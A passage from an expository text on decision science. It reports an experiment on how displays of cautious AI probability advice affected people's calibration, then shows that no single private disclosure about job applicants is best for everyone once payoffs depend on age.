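| Original, too cautious | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Recalibrated | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| Category only | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Only the cautious version improved calibration. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in every group, with no clear difference between them.

This study does not assume Bayesian updating. Each recalibrated probability corresponds to one original probability, so, apart from rounding, the two versions are equivalent in Blackwell's sense. A Bayesian who knew the conversion would learn the same from both, but the participants seem to have copied the general level of confidence they saw. At first, nearly half of their answers were within ten percentage points of certainty, although they were right only about 70 per cent of the time, so seeing a cautious example helped them.

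Participants made their final judgements after the AI was no longer available, so the study also doesn't measure the value of advice for the decision at hand. In an exploratory analysis, Hegeman and colleagues corrected each person's probabilities for over- or underconfidence and compared the results using Blackwell's order. The later judgements were barely more informative than the earlier ones, by about the same amount in all three groups. The cautious display therefore made people's numbers safer to take at face value, but added almost nothing for a reader who could make the correction herself. The experiment covered one task in one session, so it leaves open whether the improvement lasts.

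### Payoffs that depend on the hidden trait

The best private disclosure about a yes-or-no state is best only for people whose payoffs do not depend on the trait. In the example with two age groups, suppose a researcher wants to identify younger applicants who are qualified and older ones who are not. These applicants break the pattern of their age group, and they make up a quarter of all applicants. If she always guesses that an applicant fits the pattern, she is right 75 per cent of the time.

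The disclosure that is best for employers does not help the researcher. Everyone in the silent group fits the pattern, but half of those labelled "qualified" and half of those labelled "unqualified" break it, so she is still right 75 per cent of the time. The recommender could instead report whether each applicant fits the pattern. This is also private, because three quarters of each age group fit it. The researcher would then always be right, but an employer would learn nothing, because half of those who fit the pattern and half of those who break it are qualified.

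To include people like the researcher, we have to count each combination of qualification and age as a separate state. This gives four states, two for older applicants and two for younger ones. Because the two age groups share no states, Ercan's theorem implies that no private disclosure is best for everyone once payoffs may depend on age.
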